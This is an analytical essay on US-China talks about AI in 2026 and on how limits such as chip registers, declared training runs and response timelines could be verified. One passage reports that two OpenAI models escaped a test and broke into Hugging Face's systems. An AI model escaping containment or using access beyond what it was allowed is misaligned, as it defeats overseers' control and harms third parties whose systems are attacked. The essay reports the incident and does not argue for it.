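The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed mostly to talk. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed on a dialogue between their governments about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last official talks on the subject had been in May 2024.

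Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). A few days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The quoted wording is from the White House fact sheet, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "AI" where the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology.

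The two presidents differed more on what should come next. China's account of the meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*).

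On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. But he also said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", a much narrower rule. It might cover only the order to attack, while the broader rule might also cover a program that selects targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

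None of the published terms includes verification. Lonergan says the September steps aren't arms control because they have no means of verification or enforcement. The military understanding would be especially hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, and no army would let a rival read it.

Both governments have given reasons that could support some openness. Before the September summit, Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move from "opaque to more transparency". Some Chinese experts favour incident reports and early warnings. But the newsletter AI Safety in China quotes one who warns against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security matters. Inspectors would probably want information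 about several of these areas.

The governments may also want different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how China seemed to treat earlier AI talks as a way to steady overall relations, while the United States put national security officials in joint charge and focused on the technology's risks.

Chips are probably the biggest obstacle. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that American restrictions on advanced AI chips were still causing friction in November. A register of chips is one of the most practical steps towards verification, but it would show Washington how many restricted chips China had obtained and where they were. China would have good reason to refuse unless the United States promised not to use the register to enforce its export controls,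 and China might not believe such a promise.

### Proposals that need more or less verification

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty needs the most verification, because it would cap development. Inspectors would have to register chips, check what they were used for, search for hidden ones and police research. The institute accepts that the treaty would give up the American lead and might expose sensitive information, but thinks that racing to build superhuman AI would be worse. If inspectors found a forbidden training run late, the state that cheated would already have the model and could have hidden copies of it, while the state that complied would have lost months of work.

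Daley examines an agreement that would provide advance warning without a cap. The United States and China would have to declare large training runs beforehand and let a joint body monitor them, but they could keep developing AI. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips, and other countries that host chips would have to cooperate, so verification might need much the same equipment as it would for a cap. But an undeclared run would be a breach whatever its purpose, so nobody would have to prove what the model was for. A state would also gain less by cheating than it would under a cap, because it could declare a run and still go ahead with it.

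Late detection defeats this agreement too, because the warning has to come before the model exists. The other state could respond by speeding up its own work, which the agreement would allow. Whether that would be enough depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth. Daley thinks mutual warning makes sense only if both sides expect a small lead to be temporary. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading state would have little reason to give warning. The leading closed models are already several months ahead of the best open Chinese ones. That lead hasn't decided the contest so far, but this could change as AI does more of the research.

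Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual slowdown. Even with that threat, each side would still need to verify that the other had slowed down. Carrying out the threat could also punish cheating, but it would come too late if the cheater already had the model.

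Such a threat works only if China believes that compliance would end it. Iraq's leaders saw little point in cooperating with inspectors once they concluded that sanctions would stay regardless. China could also retaliate, for example by withholding rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. The Korea Times reports that Washington was still trying to resolve rare earth shortages in September.

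Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, opposes bargaining over safety. He worries that China might offer to do more on safety in exchange for chips and then do it half-heartedly. He is probably right about safety research, which outsiders can't easily judge and which depends on people wanting it to succeed. The objection is weaker for a limit that inspectors can check by counting, such as switching off 10,000 chips, because a state's reluctance doesn't affect whether the chips are off.

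Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which countries reduce risks for their own reasons and compare methods, such as how to test whether a model can design a new pathogen. He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. His approach needs no inspections, because officials can learn from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if they can't confirm what it does. Lonergan groups the September agreements with the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used during the Cold War to reduce the danger of accidents and misunderstandings.

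These measures set no limit that a state could break, but a government could still hide an incident or report it late, when the damage might already have spread. It might also not know about the incident, because governments can't use a hotline to share news that companies haven't yet discovered. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

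Governments could also make their societies better able to withstand attacks and accidents that involve AI, instead of relying on an agreement. A country can repair its software faster or prepare its hospitals for an epidemic without a rival's cooperation, so this kind of resilience needs no verification between states. It also protects against criminals and accidents, which a treaty between governments might miss.

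Resilience doesn't depend on detecting cheating in time, but it fails if an attack comes before the defences are ready. Hospitals and vaccine makers can't prepare as quickly as programmers can repair software. Resilience also does little for a government whose main fear is that a rival will gain a permanent military lead. It could still make an agreement easier to keep, because a state with good defences would lose less if the other side cheated.

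### Whether anyone could respond in time

A response has three steps: someone detects a possible violation, governments judge whether it is real, and they act. The table compares how long some of these steps take with how long it takes to cheat. It assumes that the operator copies one terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| An operator switches off a filter | Minutes |
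| An operator copies the weights | 13 minutes |
| A developer fine-tunes a large model on eight chips | About 5 hours |
| Inspectors begin a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty | 12 hours after notification at the earliest |
| A developer completes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips | About a month |
| A developer completes the same run on 32,000 chips | 90 days |
| Iraq admits its nuclear weapons work to inspectors | 5 months after the first inspection |
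| The IAEA's board sends Iran's case to the Security Council | More than 3 years after the exposure of its secret work |

Governments cannot realistically intervene while someone copies a file or switches off a filter. They could only punish the operator afterwards, and as the breakout example showed, better detection does little to deter a cheat who is almost certain to succeed before governments act. Punishment might still deter a state that would have to break the rule many times to gain much.

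Large training runs leave more time. Suppose inspectors need two weeks to notice a forbidden run, governments need two weeks to agree that it is real, and their response takes effect two weeks later. On day 42, a 90-day run would be 47% complete. The developer could copy the partly trained model but would not have the finished one. With 100,000 chips, the same developer would have finished about two weeks before the response took effect.

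Daley would shorten the process by monitoring runs in progress and agreeing on consequences in advance. These could escalate from extra inspections to suspending access to each other's markets. He points out that laboratories, cloud companies, chipmakers and intelligence agencies would all have to help, and each has its own secrets and interests. Any of them could cause delay.

An agreement could also require the host to pause a suspect cluster for three days after each alarm while inspectors investigated. False alarms would sometimes penalise an honest state. The cluster would lose about 10% of its working time if they happened once a month, but less than 1% if they happened once a year. A cheat could ignore the order to pause, but that refusal would be much easier to judge than a puzzling instrument reading. North Korea's refusal of a special inspection similarly gave the IAEA's board a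 clear reason to go to the Security Council.

The Security Council couldn't enforce an agreement between the United States and China, because each can veto its decisions. In the Iraqi, Iranian and North Korean cases, powerful states pressured weaker ones. The United States and China could restrict trade with each other, restart their own AI development or threaten something worse. Restarting would probably be quickest if the chips still worked, but a state that restarted after 90 days would still be about 90 days behind.

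### What would show whether the obstacle is will or technique

Governments can say they would accept verification if the technology were ready, and some of their next decisions would show whether they mean it.

Several measures need no new technology, such as counting the chips in the largest data centres and making chipmakers disclose their sales records. If the US and Chinese governments refused even these, they couldn't blame immature technology. They might sincerely fear exposing secrets, but a government that demanded chip counts in the other country and refused them at home would be showing a lack of political will.

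Government spending on verification would also be informative. The technical pilots have been small, and a government that wanted to know whether verification works at scale could pay for a trial on thousands of chips and offer one of its own data centres. This would also respond directly to the request in "Pacing the Frontier".

If both governments had set a pass mark beforehand, and one demanded more without new evidence after the verification system met it, the obstacle would be political. If they provided the money and access and the system still missed cheating or leaked secrets, the obstacle would be technical. The kind of obstacle might differ from one limit to another. Two willing governments could probably count chips in large data centres, but they don't yet have a reliable way to check a filter.

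The dialogue between the United States and China could give an earlier sign. Ng reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December 2026. They could ask their experts to test verification methods jointly, without committing to any limit, much as governments had seismologists do before the later test-ban treaty. It would be hard to attribute a refusal to shortcomings in the technology.
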